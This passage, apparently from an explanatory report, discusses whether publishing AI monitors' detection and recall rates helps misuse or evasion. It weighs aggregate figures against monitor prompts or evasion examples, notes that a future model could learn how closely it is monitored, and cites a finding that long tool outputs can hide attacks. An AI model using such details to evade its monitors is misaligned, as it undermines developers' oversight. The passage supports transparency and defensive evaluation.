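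Changes to the alert system can also lower the count. If the developer starts merging duplicate alerts, it should keep publishing the unmerged count so that readers can compare months.

### Does publishing detection rates help people avoid detection?

Published reports could help someone who wants to misuse a model find the failure with the lowest recall or the product with the least coverage. A future model might also learn from them how closely its developer monitors it. A reader raised this concern when OpenAI described its internal monitoring in March 2026. One of the company's researchers replied that other developers seemed to monitor less, and that making monitoring an industry norm was more important.

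The objection is much stronger for some details than for others. An attacker who learns that a detector's recall is 90% still doesn't know which failures it misses. A list of unmonitored systems, the wording of a monitor's prompt or examples of successful evasions would help them far more. Users who can make many attempts may also discover a detector's weaknesses without any report, while customers and regulators can't easily measure its recall themselves.

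Researchers already distinguish between attack information to publish and attack information to withhold. Abbasi and colleagues found that longer tool outputs can hide an attack. They published this finding because attackers already control the length of those outputs and other evaluators need to test for the effect. They described the procedure but released no other attack material.

A developer can publish overall rates and give the details to independent evaluators. If recall is very low for one kind of failure, it may be reasonable to withhold that figure until the developer has fixed the problem. But the report should state that a result is missing and when it will appear. Suppose recall is 95% for four kinds of failure and 20% for a fifth. If the developer leaves out the fifth without saying so, readers will see an average of 95% instead of 80%, and they will rely too heavily on the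 monitor to catch a kind of failure that it usually misses.
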